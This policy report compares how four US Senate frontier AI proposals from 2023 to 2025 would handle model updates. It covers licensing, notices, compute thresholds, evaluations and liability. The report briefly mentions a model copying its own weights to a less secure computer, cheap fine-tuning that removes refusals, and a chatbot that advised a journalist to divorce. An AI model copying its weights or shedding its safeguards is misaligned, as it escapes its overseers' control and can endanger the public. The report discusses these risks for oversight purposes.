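# How US Senate frontier AI frameworks of 2023 to 2025 would handle model updates

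## Model updates and the four Senate documents

Between September 2023 and September 2025, US senators from both parties published four proposals for federal oversight of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Two are frameworks, which describe what a future law should contain, and two are bills. Each would require companies to obtain a license, have their models tested, notify a federal agency, or do some combination of these before releasing a model to the public.

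After releasing a model, developers usually continue to retrain it, fix its faults, connect it to new tools and open it to new users. An agency that checks the version released in January may learn little about the version in use by June. But a rule that treated every correction as a new product would delay repairs. The value of checking a model at release therefore depends a good deal on how the law treats updates.

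### How a released model changes

A language model such as GPT-4 is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training and determine how the model responds. People use the weights together with a surrounding system. That system includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input), often tools such as web search, and safeguards, which are the training, filters and access rules meant to prevent dangerous outputs or uses. A model update is any change a developer makes to the model or this surrounding system after first release. A version is one identifiable state of the model as users encounter it at a given time.

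An AI product can become a rather different system while keeping the same name and icon. Between January and June, for example, the company behind a student's homework helper might train the model further on marked essays, rewrite the system prompt so that the helper stops giving finished answers, and switch on web search.

Some updates change a model's weights. A developer can retrain the model from scratch or fine-tune it, which means training the existing model further, usually with far less computation than the original training took. Fine-tuning can add a skill, alter the model's tone, or weaken a refusal that earlier training put in place.

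Other updates leave the weights unchanged. A system prompt is text, so a developer can replace it in minutes without any training. New tools can matter more than they appear to, because a model that could only describe how to break into a computer may be able to attempt it once it can run code. A developer also updates its model when it changes the safeguards, whether by closing a loophole or by loosening a filter that customers complained about.

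A change in access is an odd case because the system itself may stay the same. A developer might move a model from a few vetted testers to the general public, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall the copies.

A developer may also release a numbered successor, such as a version 5 that follows version 4. The successor may come from a new training run or from further work on the old weights, and outsiders often cannot tell which. A model can also change substantially while keeping its name. A law that defined the models it covered by product name would be easy to get around, so the drafters needed another way to define them.

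### Four possible legal answers

A legislature can respond to a model update by requiring relicensing, notification, re-evaluation, or nothing. Relicensing means the developer must obtain a new license for the changed version, where a license is government permission without which the activity is unlawful. Notification means the developer must tell the government about the change, but this duty alone does not require the developer to wait for consent. Re-evaluation means testing the changed version when an earlier version has already been tested.

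If the developer of the homework helper wants to switch on web search, relicensing keeps the feature off until an agency agrees. Under notification, the developer files a form and may switch the feature on the same afternoon. Under re-evaluation, someone runs the tests again, and the consequences of a bad result depend on a separate rule, if the law has one. If the law attaches no step to the update, the developer can go ahead, but the company might still have to pay if the new feature hurts someone. The 2023 framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal has a heading on that kind of liability.

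These duties are independent, so a law can impose one without the others. An agency could renew a license based on paperwork, without a new test. A law can require notice of an update without giving anyone the power to refuse it, and it can require a test without setting a pass mark.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) works in this last way. Developers must take part in federal testing and the government reports the results to them, but no score bars a model from release. The blog Chemical Facility Security News, in its *Review* (2025) of the bill, observed that the bill gives the Department of Energy no regulatory oversight of developers, but still called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because developers face a penalty if they don't supply information. That description seems fair, since fines start at $1 million a day.

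### The documents and their status

The four documents come from two groups of senators. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, then chair and ranking member of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote the earliest document and introduced S.2938 two years later. Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King set out their framework in a letter to Senate colleagues, which the Office of Senator Reed (2024) published. With Maggie Hassan, they then introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, or S.5616. The sponsors based that bill on the framework, according to the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

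| Document | Date | Senators | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | September 2023 | Blumenthal (D-Conn.), Hawley (R-Mo.) | Framework |
| Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks | April 16, 2024 | Romney (R-Utah), Reed (D-R.I.), Moran (R-Kan.), King (I-Maine) | Framework, attached to a letter |
| Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S.5616) | December 19, 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan (D-N.H.) | Bill, 118th Congress |
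| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S.2938) | September 29, 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Bill, 119th Congress |

None of the four documents had become law by December 2026, and the frameworks could not have, because they were not bills. A bill must pass both chambers and then get the president's signature or survive a veto, and it lapses when the two-year Congress in which it was introduced ends. S.5616 was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended, and it lapsed there.

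S.2938 went to the same committee and has lasted longer. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that a year later its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Two weeks after Solender's report, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

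Democrats won both chambers in that election. On December 1, the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a leading House bill on frontier models (the most advanced ones) as still under revision. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring treated safety rules for such models as business for the next Congress, which convenes in January 2027 (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*). If S.2938 has not passed by then, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

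### The compute threshold

Three of the four documents define the models they cover at least partly by training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. An operation is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. If a model is above the threshold and meets any other conditions in the definition, it is a covered model and the proposal's duties apply to it. The 2023 framework has no compute threshold and refers instead to "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as an example.

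S.5616 would also require the owners of very large data centers to report them, with the cutoff set at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. To give a sense of scale, a data center running continuously at that speed would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations.

The Romney group took the figure from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. In the senators' letter, the Office of Senator Reed says the order required developers of models above this threshold to report to the Department of Commerce. The senators used the same threshold for a stricter requirement, a license.

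A compute threshold is useful because a developer can know roughly which side of it a model will fall on before anyone tests the model. The threshold is harder to apply to updates. A new system prompt uses no training compute and fine-tuning generally uses little, so whether an updated version exceeds the threshold often depends on whether the original model's training compute counts toward its total.

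### What silence means in a framework and in a bill

When a framework has no rule on some point, little can be inferred from the omission. The April 2024 document does not even settle who would issue the licenses. It lists four candidates, ranging from the Department of Commerce to an entirely new agency. According to the Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Romney hoped it would be a "starting point for discussion", and the sponsors invited public responses until May 17. The trade publication MeriTalk also described it as a discussion framework and not yet formal legislation. Senators who had not chosen a regulator had probably not decided how to handle model updates either. Much the same is true of the Office of Senator Blumenthal's framework, where the whole licensing scheme is one paragraph with no defined terms.

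A bill's silence on updates matters more because its text would become law if Congress passed it as written. Developers, officials and judges would then have to work out from that text what an update requires, even if the sponsors had meant to address the question later.

The bills' silence on updates could be read either way. A developer would argue that Congress knew models change and chose to attach no duty to the changes. The agency would reply that S.5616 puts its duties on "any person seeking to deploy" a covered model, and that these words cover a changed version as easily as an original one. Both bills define "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, which does not clearly settle the argument. A committee could still add the missing rule before a bill passes.

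Regulations could fill part of the gap, but the two bills give agencies different powers to issue them. S.5616 would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations on evaluation and review within a year of enactment, and would let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for developers' duties. These powers would probably allow regulations to specify how large a change requires a new test, or when a notice is due. The Secretary could only recommend that Congress change which models are covered. The Under Secretary's office also could not require evaluations for risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber ones, however much an update had altered the model in other respects.

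S.2938 leaves less to regulation. It contains no general power to make rules. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the definition would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The Secretary would still run the testing program and could request materials from developers, so a policy on updates might develop from how officials ran the program, without a formal rule.

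A court could have the final say on any rule an agency wrote. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal judges no longer accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute merely because it is reasonable. An agency whose regulation treated every new system prompt as a deployment would have to persuade a judge that this was the best reading of the law, or that Congress had left the choice to the agency.

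### The answer in brief

None of the four documents contains an express rule for model updates. The framework from the Office of Senator Reed would have the requirements and the compute threshold "reevaluated", not models, and the clause headed "Updates" in S.2938 is about a plan that the Secretary of Energy would revise for Congress every year.

How each text would handle a model update depends on what it attaches its duties to. The 2023 framework attaches them to the company, so a developer that already held a license would probably not need another one for an update. The April 2024 framework requires a license to release a frontier model, so whether an update needs a new license depends on whether the changed version counts as a new release. S.5616 raises nearly the same question, but it requires an evaluation and a notice instead of a license. The main duty under S.2938 is to take part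 in a testing program, and that duty most likely continues through every update without requiring anyone to approve the update.

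## Licensing the company: the Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework on September 7, 2023, while the subcommittee they led was holding hearings on AI. Witnesses had testified on May 16 and July 25, and three more discussed the framework on September 12. The framework describes its licensing scheme in only five sentences, which could mean either that a company gets one license covering all its models or that the government handles each model separately. Updates would create far more work if each model were handled separately.

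### The licensing paragraph

The framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The requirement applies to development and doesn't mention release, so a company could have to register before anyone outside had seen its model. A company that keeps improving a model after launch is still developing it, and would presumably stay registered.

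The high-risk category depends on use, so an update that adds a new use could bring a company into the scheme for the first time. For example, a company that sells software for sorting holiday photos by date probably has no duty to register, but adding a feature that identifies people by their faces could create one. A customer who found a way to match faces with the old software might have the same effect, because the senators did not specify whose use counts.

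The next sentence calls for "the registration of information about AI models" and makes licensing conditional on developers maintaining programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data a company collects and trains on) and adverse incident reporting. For model updates, "maintaining" is probably the most important word in the paragraph, because a company can't maintain a testing program by running it once before launch and then shutting it down.

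The oversight body could also audit "companies seeking licenses" and work with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general. But the senators did not say what a license would allow a company to do, which might be to train a model, to release one, or to be in the business at all. They also did not say how long a license would last or how a company would renew it. The relation between registering and getting a license is a little unclear too. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a note for the law firm's clients, treats them as separate steps, with companies submitting information on their models as part of the license application.

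### One license for the company or one for each model

If the license belongs to the company, an update needs no new license. The makers of the homework helper would test the change under their own program, keep the records in case of an audit, and switch the feature on. If the scheme works model by model, each new version would have to be registered with the oversight body and perhaps approved.

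Most of the framework's wording suggests that the license would belong to the company. Companies would register, developers would maintain the programs, and the body would audit companies. Six weeks earlier, Blumenthal had proposed "a licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development", according to the July 25 volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, asked the same day for licenses for "people and organizations", with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm.

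The paragraph offers some support, though less, for licensing each model. The registered information is about models, the senators' example is a model, and developers test models before deployment. Some readers understood the scheme this way. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) supported "issuing licenses for advanced general-purpose AI models like GPT-4". It also called for a fast-track form for approving models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those that forecast demand. Such a form only makes sense if the oversight body approves models.

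The hearings don't settle whether a license would cover the developer or its tools, because speakers kept moving between the two. In the May 16 volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license. He asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether the tools OpenAI was creating should need one too, and Altman agreed. Yet the penalty Graham described for misconduct was that the developer would go out of business. Altman later proposed licensing "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and "effort" could mean a company, a training run or a model.

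Outside readers had the same trouble. The law firm Pillsbury understood the May witnesses to be proposing a license for each AI program that met safety requirements. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quoted its own director on the need "to license AI software", then immediately wrote about licensing firms.

The most natural reading of the paragraph seems to be that a company license and a register of models can work together. A bus company, for example, might hold one operating license and give the authorities a list of its buses. When it buys another bus, it updates the list, and its fitness to run buses is not reviewed again. A new version of an AI model could likewise be added to the register without new permission, though the senators did not specify this.

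Their example, "GPT-4", makes the problem harder because the name covered more than one version of the model. Altman spoke in May of "the current version of GPT-4", and told Hawley that OpenAI sometimes had to pull things back or add new limits. This hardly affects a company license, since the name only indicates how advanced a developer's work has to be. It matters much more for a register of models, because an entry for "GPT-4" might cover everything OpenAI ever sold under that name, or only the version running on the day it registered.

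### When the registered model changes

The framework has no rule on updating registered information. Under a separate heading, it would require developers to tell users and business customers about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. An official could reasonably argue that this duty includes correcting an accuracy figure that an update has made wrong. The developer could answer that the figure was true when disclosed. Either side could be right, because the framework sets no deadline and doesn't define how large a change makes an entry out of date.

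Some updates might leave a model's entry fully accurate. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, gave the Senate Judiciary Committee an example in May. A month after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, which connect the chatbot to outside services. Other programmers soon built Auto-GPT, a system that could access the internet and write source code. Marcus said it frightened him, and that an outside agency should want reassurance about cybersecurity before a company released a product like this.

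A register that recorded only how OpenAI had trained GPT-4 would not have included the plugins. The framework's public database might have included them, because it would hold "A.I. model and system information", and plugins are arguably part of the system. The framework's licensing paragraph, however, mentions only models.

The phrase "pre-deployment testing" is ambiguous in a similar way because the framework doesn't define deployment. It could require OpenAI to test GPT-4 only before its first release, or to test each later version before releasing it as well. The second reading fits better with the requirement that developers maintain a program, since under the first, a company that released one model and then only updated it would be maintaining a program with no tests to run.

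In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) told Senator John Kennedy that OpenAI tested any completely new model extensively and ran a subset of those tests on "small tweaks to existing models." A safety board also reviewed models likely to have much greater and more novel capabilities than earlier ones, often because OpenAI had used far more computing power to train them. The board did not review models that were technically comparable to ones already in use.

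A company license would probably leave this sorting to the company. OpenAI would decide which changes were small tweaks, choose the tests and judge the results. That saves time if the company judges well. The approach is weakest for an update like the plugins, where the risk comes from what people connect to the model and a comparison of technical features might show little difference. The oversight body could try to set standards for how developers sort their updates, but the framework gives it no express power to write rules.

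Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before the public could use them, but that it was hard to find all of a system's bad behaviors without first deploying it widely. If he was right, developers will learn about some faults from their users and fix them with updates, and a testing program that stopped at launch would not cover those updates.

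At the same hearing, Bengio warned that once a company has published a model's weights, other people can cheaply tune the model to a new task, such as behaving like an online troll. Training such a model in the first place could cost a hundred million dollars. He admitted that he didn't know how to fix the problem, but suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large models this way. The original developer's testing program would not cover the troll version. The maker of that version might not count as a company developing a sophisticated general-purpose model, and so might not have to register.

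### Audits and the loss of a license

Taken literally, the power to audit "companies seeking licenses" ends on the day a company gets its license, which is odd because most updates come after that. The wording may just be loose drafting. According to Crowell & Moring, Blumenthal said at the September hearing that neither senator had "pride of ownership" over the framework and that they wanted detailed comments on it. The senators may also have expected licenses to expire, so that every holder would eventually be seeking one again.

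The word "seeking" makes more sense if each model needs a license, since a developer that releases a new version every few weeks would always be seeking the next one. This is one of the few places where the wording suggests licensing each model rather than the company. The summary in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, refers to "compliance with oversight audits" without limiting them to applicants. A bill could make clear that audits also cover license holders by adding "or holding" after "seeking".

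An agency would still need qualified staff to carry out audits. In May, Blumenthal told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise, the witnesses' companies would "run circles around them". Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, classed audits, assessments and controls after deployment as half-measures in his September testimony, according to Crowell & Moring's summary. He thought they were worth having, but feared that they let lawmakers feel they had done enough.

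The framework doesn't mention suspending or revoking a license. Since a license is conditional on the four programs, a company that abandoned one of them could presumably lose its license. The senators had heard the idea of revocation, because Graham told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the new agency should be able to take a license away, and Altman replied that this should clearly be among its powers. It isn't clear whether the senators left revocation out deliberately or thought it was implied.

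Revoking a company's license would be a drastic response to one bad update. It could take every model the company offers off the market, including those that work well, and officials might never dare to do it. Marcus wanted a monitoring agency that would keep reviewing products after release, "with authority to call things back". In July, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly proposed mandatory recalls of systems that broke the rules.

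Marcus also said that he would have temporarily withdrawn Microsoft's chatbot Sydney from the market after it advised a journalist to get a divorce, but Microsoft did not do so. The framework provides no power to order a recall or to make a developer go back to an earlier version, though going back would often be the simplest way to fix a bad update.

The short Crowell & Moring account of the September hearing does not mention modified models or withdrawn licenses. In the oral testimony on May 16, nobody asked whether a license holder would have to apply again after changing a model.

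### After a bad update

Suppose a licensed developer updates its chatbot, and the new version starts giving confident but wrong advice about mixing medicines, a danger that Blumenthal raised in May. The developer's incident reporting program should pick up the first injuries. The framework does not set a deadline for reporting them or require the report to name the version involved.

The oversight body would also run a public database to inform consumers and researchers of significant adverse incidents and harmful failures. Independent researchers would get access to the data they need to evaluate a model's performance. If injuries began in a particular week, researchers could link them to a model update only if someone had recorded when the version changed.

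Liability works better for updates than licensing does. Under the framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, the oversight body and private citizens could both take action against companies whose "models and systems" cause harm. A patient hurt by the June version wouldn't have to prove that it needed a new license, and it wouldn't matter whether the developer had changed the weights or only the system prompt. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for their users' posts, does not apply to AI. If Congress did so, the company could not use that law as a defense.

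Hawley favored lawsuits. In May he asked the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. By the time a court heard the case, the developer might have updated the model many times, and the patient could have trouble showing how the faulty version had behaved.

When another company has built its product on the model, either that company or the developer might have to pay for harm the product causes. Altman wrote that each party should be responsible for the choices it controls. By that principle, the developer would usually be responsible for an update, since a pharmacy whose help desk runs on the model may not even know the model has changed.

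The Center for AI Policy wanted developers to be jointly liable with whoever misused their systems, so that a victim could recover the full sum from either. For models that caused more than $100 million in tangible damage, it recommended strict liability, which means that the victim need not prove carelessness. A developer that had updated such a model could not defend itself by showing that it had tested the change properly, though much of the argument in an ordinary negligence case would be about that testing.

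### What Congress still had to define

CSET wrote that before the government could license firms, it would need to define safety, responsibility and the harms that companies should guard against. The Center for AI Policy asked for specific criteria to determine which systems need a license. It wanted the oversight body to examine a model's technical safeguards before granting a license, and to adjust its thresholds over time because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. Neither organization listed model updates among the things to define.

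In some cases, the type of threshold would determine whether an update required a developer to be licensed. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff in May that a compute threshold would be easiest to set, but that he would prefer one based on what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents. Under a capability threshold, an update that gave a model this ability could bring its developer under the licensing scheme for the first time, even if the extra training used little compute.

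According to CSET, news reports said the framework was expected to become the basis of a bill. Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill covering the liability part, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, a few weeks before the July hearing. The licensing part has not become law, and the two senators' 2025 bill, S.2938, does not include a licensing requirement.

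## Licensing each release: the Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework of April 2024

The two-page framework that Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King published in April 2024 ties the license to a model's release instead of to the company. Even a developer with a long record of safe releases would need permission for its next frontier model. Updates therefore matter more than under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework.

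### Notice before training, a license before release

Under the framework from the Office of Senator Reed, developers would have to notify the "oversight entity", a placeholder for whichever agency Congress chose, when developing a frontier model and before starting training runs. The entity would not have to reply. Developers would also have to build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and protect the model from leaks and theft.

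The second checkpoint comes before release, when the developer must undergo an evaluation and obtain a license. This time the developer has to wait for an answer, and the framework sets no deadline. That is tolerable for a model that took a year to build, but it could be a serious problem when the developer needs to release a fix made in an afternoon.

The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four threats. Officials could not refuse a license because a new version gave worse medical advice or wrote more convincing scam emails. In their letter, the senators acknowledge fraud, bias and disinformation as concerns but leave them to other proposals.

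Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would also report big purchases and heavy use to officials. Retraining a model from scratch would probably appear in those reports even if the developer sent no notice, but a light fine-tuning run probably would not.

The definition of a frontier model raises two further problems for updates. It covers only models "developed in the future", so a model already on the market would not need a license, but the senators did not say whether it would need one if its developer kept training it after the law took effect. The definition also excludes models above the compute threshold unless they are general-purpose or intended for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. An enormous weather model might therefore be exempt until its developer decided to sell it for chemical engineering, even if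 the weights stayed the same.

### Tiered licenses

The license would also determine how widely the developer could share the model. For example, a low-risk model might get a license for open-source deployment, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or "limited public use". The senators did not say how many tiers there would be, who would vet the customers, or how many members of the public a limited license would allow.

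The framework also needs to define "open-source". A draft statute by Dean W. Ball distinguishes publishing only a model's weights from publishing the weights, code and training data under an open-source license. It treats running a model on the developer's servers and putting it on customers' devices as two other forms of distribution. Under the senators' framework, a developer that moved a model from its own servers to customers' phones could not be sure whether it had changed tiers.

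Mistakes are hardest to correct in the open release tier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, told the senators that anyone with the weights can quickly and cheaply undo the fine-tuning that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. It recommended that officials treat a model intended for public download as if it had no such fine-tuning. Under that approach, the same model could pass the evaluation for vetted customers and fail the one for open release.

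### Whether fine-tuning is a training run

The framework sets no minimum size for a "training run". Read broadly, the notice requirement would apply to every fine-tuning run on a frontier model, including the many experiments that never reach a customer.

The senators more likely had large training runs in mind. They begin the hardware part of their framework by observing that training a frontier model would take "tremendous computing resources", which isn't true of most fine-tuning. They mention training runs only once in their letter, when they describe the executive order's rule that cloud companies report runs for the most advanced models when foreign customers are involved. The duty to notify also applies to "developing a frontier model", and a company adjusting the tone of a finished model may not be developing one. A small fine-tuning run probably needs no notice, though a bill would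 have to make that clear.

Even the broad reading would not cover updates that involve no training, such as connecting the model to laboratory equipment. When a developer does train a model, the notice may come too early to be very informative because, as MIRI pointed out, nobody can currently know what a model will be able to do until after training.

It is also unclear who would have to send the notice. Suppose a startup downloads a model released openly under a license and fine-tunes it to find security flaws. Ball's draft would make the startup the developer of the fine-tuned model. The senators did not define "developer", so the startup could argue that the duty belongs to the original model's maker, which may not know the startup exists.

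### Whether each version is a release

The framework requires a license "prior to release" but does not specify whether this means a model's first release or the release of each version. If only the first release counts, the developer needs one license and can then update the model freely within its tier. If each version counts, every update offered to customers could need a license.

The framework moves from hardware to development to deployment, as if a model passed through each stage once, which gives some support to the reading that it covers a single release. The senators also wrote about licensing "models", never versions. Requiring every small correction to wait for a federal evaluation would also fit poorly with their wish to keep American companies ahead of foreign rivals.

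But software companies and people in AI policy routinely speak of releasing a new version. According to *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, by the advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to temporarily withhold "the release of GPT-5.6". ARI counted this request as part of a de facto licensing scheme. A numbered successor is easy to classify as a release, but it is harder to classify a model that changes overnight and keeps its name.

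The purpose of the evaluation is probably the better argument for licensing each version. Officials would be checking the safeguards in a particular model. If a developer needed only one license, it could get it for a cautious version and release a less cautious replacement the following week, which the senators are very unlikely to have wanted. But requiring a new license only for substantial changes could also prevent this, and the framework has no test for what counts as the same model.

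### Three changes to a licensed model

Suppose a developer has a license to offer a frontier model to vetted customers, in this case forty university chemistry labs. In the spring, the developer fine-tunes the model on recent papers to make it better at planning experiments. This changes the weights, but the developer offers the new version to the same labs under the same tier.

The framework can be read about equally well as requiring a new license here or not requiring one. The new version builds on the original training, so it probably remains above the compute threshold, but the developer needs another license only if offering this version counts as another release. The case for requiring one gets stronger as the model gets better at chemistry, because officials approved the safeguards for a less capable model. A successor trained from scratch above the threshold would almost certainly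 need a license.

In the summer, the developer opens the model to the general public without changing the weights. Under the framework, it would fairly clearly need a wider license, because its current one lets it share the model only with vetted customers. The senators did not describe how to get a wider license, so officials might repeat the whole evaluation or only reconsider the tier. They would have good reason to repeat at least some of the evaluation, since safeguards that work among forty known labs may fail when anyone can try to get around them. A developer that moved a model from the public back to vetted customers would presumably need no permission.

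In the fall, the labs complain that the model refuses harmless questions about pesticides, so the developer loosens a filter meant to block help with chemical weapons. This weakens the safeguards without changing the weights or the tier.

This update goes against the purpose of the license, but the framework doesn't clearly require the developer to apply again. The developer has a separate duty to incorporate safeguards, which officials could reasonably treat as lasting for as long as the model is in use. On that reading, the developer would violate the duty if the remaining safeguards were too weak. However, officials might not find out. The framework says only that developers "could be required" to report on what they do to reduce the four risks, and it has no penalties or audits.

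The requirement that the model itself has "incorporated" the safeguards is also difficult to apply to filters, because a filter is often a separate program that screens what goes into a model and what comes out. If officials ignored such filters when evaluating the model, removing one later would not affect the license. If they counted them, they would in effect be licensing the model and the filter together, and replacing the filter would change what they had approved.

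The second approach makes more sense because MIRI considered monitoring inputs and outputs more effective than safety fine-tuning, though still imperfect. This also means a developer can easily switch off some of the most useful safeguards.

### The promised reviews

The regular reviews that the senators promised would cover the rules, not licensed models. The Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024) says that "safeguards" would be reevaluated, which could suggest that officials would keep checking the filters and refusals in each licensed model. But the word seems to mean the rules themselves, because the previous sentence says that an agency would oversee these safeguards and that they would apply to the most advanced models. The letter, printed on the same page, uses "requirements" in the matching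 sentence.

The oversight entity would also study new risks and report them to Congress. The framework expressly provides no other response if the entity learns that an update has made a licensed model dangerous.

A review of the threshold could still affect updates indirectly. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly and expected it to fall, because the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in April 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later.

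If the threshold fell to that level, some models already in use would become frontier models without ever having been licensed. It would be too late to license them before release, so the next update might be the first chance to require a license, but only if an update counts as a release.

The framework doesn't specify when a license expires, how a developer would renew it, or whether officials could revoke it. Under a literal reading, a license granted in 2027 would still be valid in 2037, though the senators may have left these details for a bill. An expiry date would have covered many updates without a definition of "update", because a developer renewing its license could submit its current version.

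A power to revoke would help with a model that runs on the developer's own servers but would do much less about one that people had already downloaded.

### What the public responses left out

MIRI and the medical technology trade group AdvaMed (2024) published their responses to the senators. Neither response discusses whether a modified model needs a new license, what should happen if a model becomes more capable after release, or how a license would be renewed. Other organizations may have sent responses that they never published.

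AdvaMed's medical imaging division supported the framework largely because it was narrow. It asked the senators to keep frontier models separate from the AI used in medical devices, which it said relied on other types of models and did not pose the same level of risk. But if a manufacturer fine-tuned a licensed frontier model to read X-rays, the new version might still count as a frontier model because of the original model's training.

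MIRI came closer to addressing model updates. It mainly asked officials to also evaluate whether a model might act dangerously on its own, for example by copying its weights to a less secure computer, and it wanted regular evaluations "from the training stage onward". Those could include evaluations after release, but MIRI specifically recommended testing during development and before deployment.

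MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) lists six recommendations. The closest to a continuing check on licensed models is external audits, but MIRI did not say how often auditors should return. MIRI also warned that researchers do not yet know how to measure everything a model can do. This is a good reason to test a licensed model again once the methods improve, but MIRI used it to argue for more research.

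The Senate did not settle these matters either. The four senators had addressed their letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reports that a bipartisan Senate report published soon afterwards largely avoided discussing the threat to human life. Romney told Roll Call in June that the United States had taken no regulatory action to restrict the most dangerous uses of AI. He and his colleagues dropped the license when they introduced their bill in December.

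## From license to notice and review: the December 2024 bill (S.5616)

S.5616 replaces the license with a notice. A developer would test its own model and send the results to the Department of Commerce, and could then release the model unless an official prohibited it. The April framework required a developer that heard nothing from the government to keep waiting, but the bill would probably let it go ahead, so an update that officials had no time to examine would reach customers.

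The senators also dropped the license tiers and the notice before training. The Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, who would run a new review office, could prohibit a deployment or let it proceed, but would have no express power to limit it to vetted customers.

The sponsors did not explain why the bill dropped the license. In the announcement from Senator Hassan's office, Moran said they had written the bill after hearing from the tech industry, government and others. Companies may well have objected to needing a license.

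### The procedure

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, section 5(c) | Developer | Before deployment |
| Notice with the results, section 8(d) | Developer | None in the bill |
| Review, section 5(d) | Under Secretary, who may decline | 90 days from accepting the notice |
| Prohibition, section 5(e) | Under Secretary | Must tell the developer within 5 days of finishing the review |
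| Rereview of a prohibited model, section 5(e) | Under Secretary, if the developer asks | 90 days from receiving the request |
| Appeal, section 5(e) | Secretary of Commerce | 90 days |

The Under Secretary would design the evaluation with help from agencies such as the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency. The developer would then run it, which is why the sponsors called it a "take-home test". Officials would only grade the developer's results, using standard rubrics, though they could ask for more materials during a review. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* instead describes the new office as the body that would "evaluate and test" models.

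The test would compare a model with a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without access to any covered model. This makes it a poor measure of an update. If the January version of a model gave some help with growing a pathogen and the June version gave slightly more, the June result would show the total help. An official would have to compare the two sets of results to see what the update added.

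Once the notice arrives, the Under Secretary "may" open a review. Officials would grade the results, decide whether the developer had done enough to reduce the risks, and check that it had followed the rest of the law. They would have 90 days from "the acceptance of written notice", which could be later than the day it arrived.

The senators probably took that phrase from the law on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which vets foreign purchases of American companies. The sponsors' announcement compares the two processes, and the US Code (2014) has nearly the same wording with a 30-day limit. The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* required the committee to explain in writing what was missing from an incomplete notice, and paused the committee's deadlines when government funding lapsed. S.5616 has neither rule, so an office that was slow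 to accept notices could delay its own deadline, and a long government shutdown could use up much of the 90 days.

If the review finds that a model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary may prohibit its deployment and must explain why. The prohibition is again discretionary, so a model could fail its review and still be deployed. A developer whose model failed both the review and a rereview, and who then appealed to the Secretary, could spend about 280 days on the process, not counting the time spent preparing each request.

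### The "presumption of approval"

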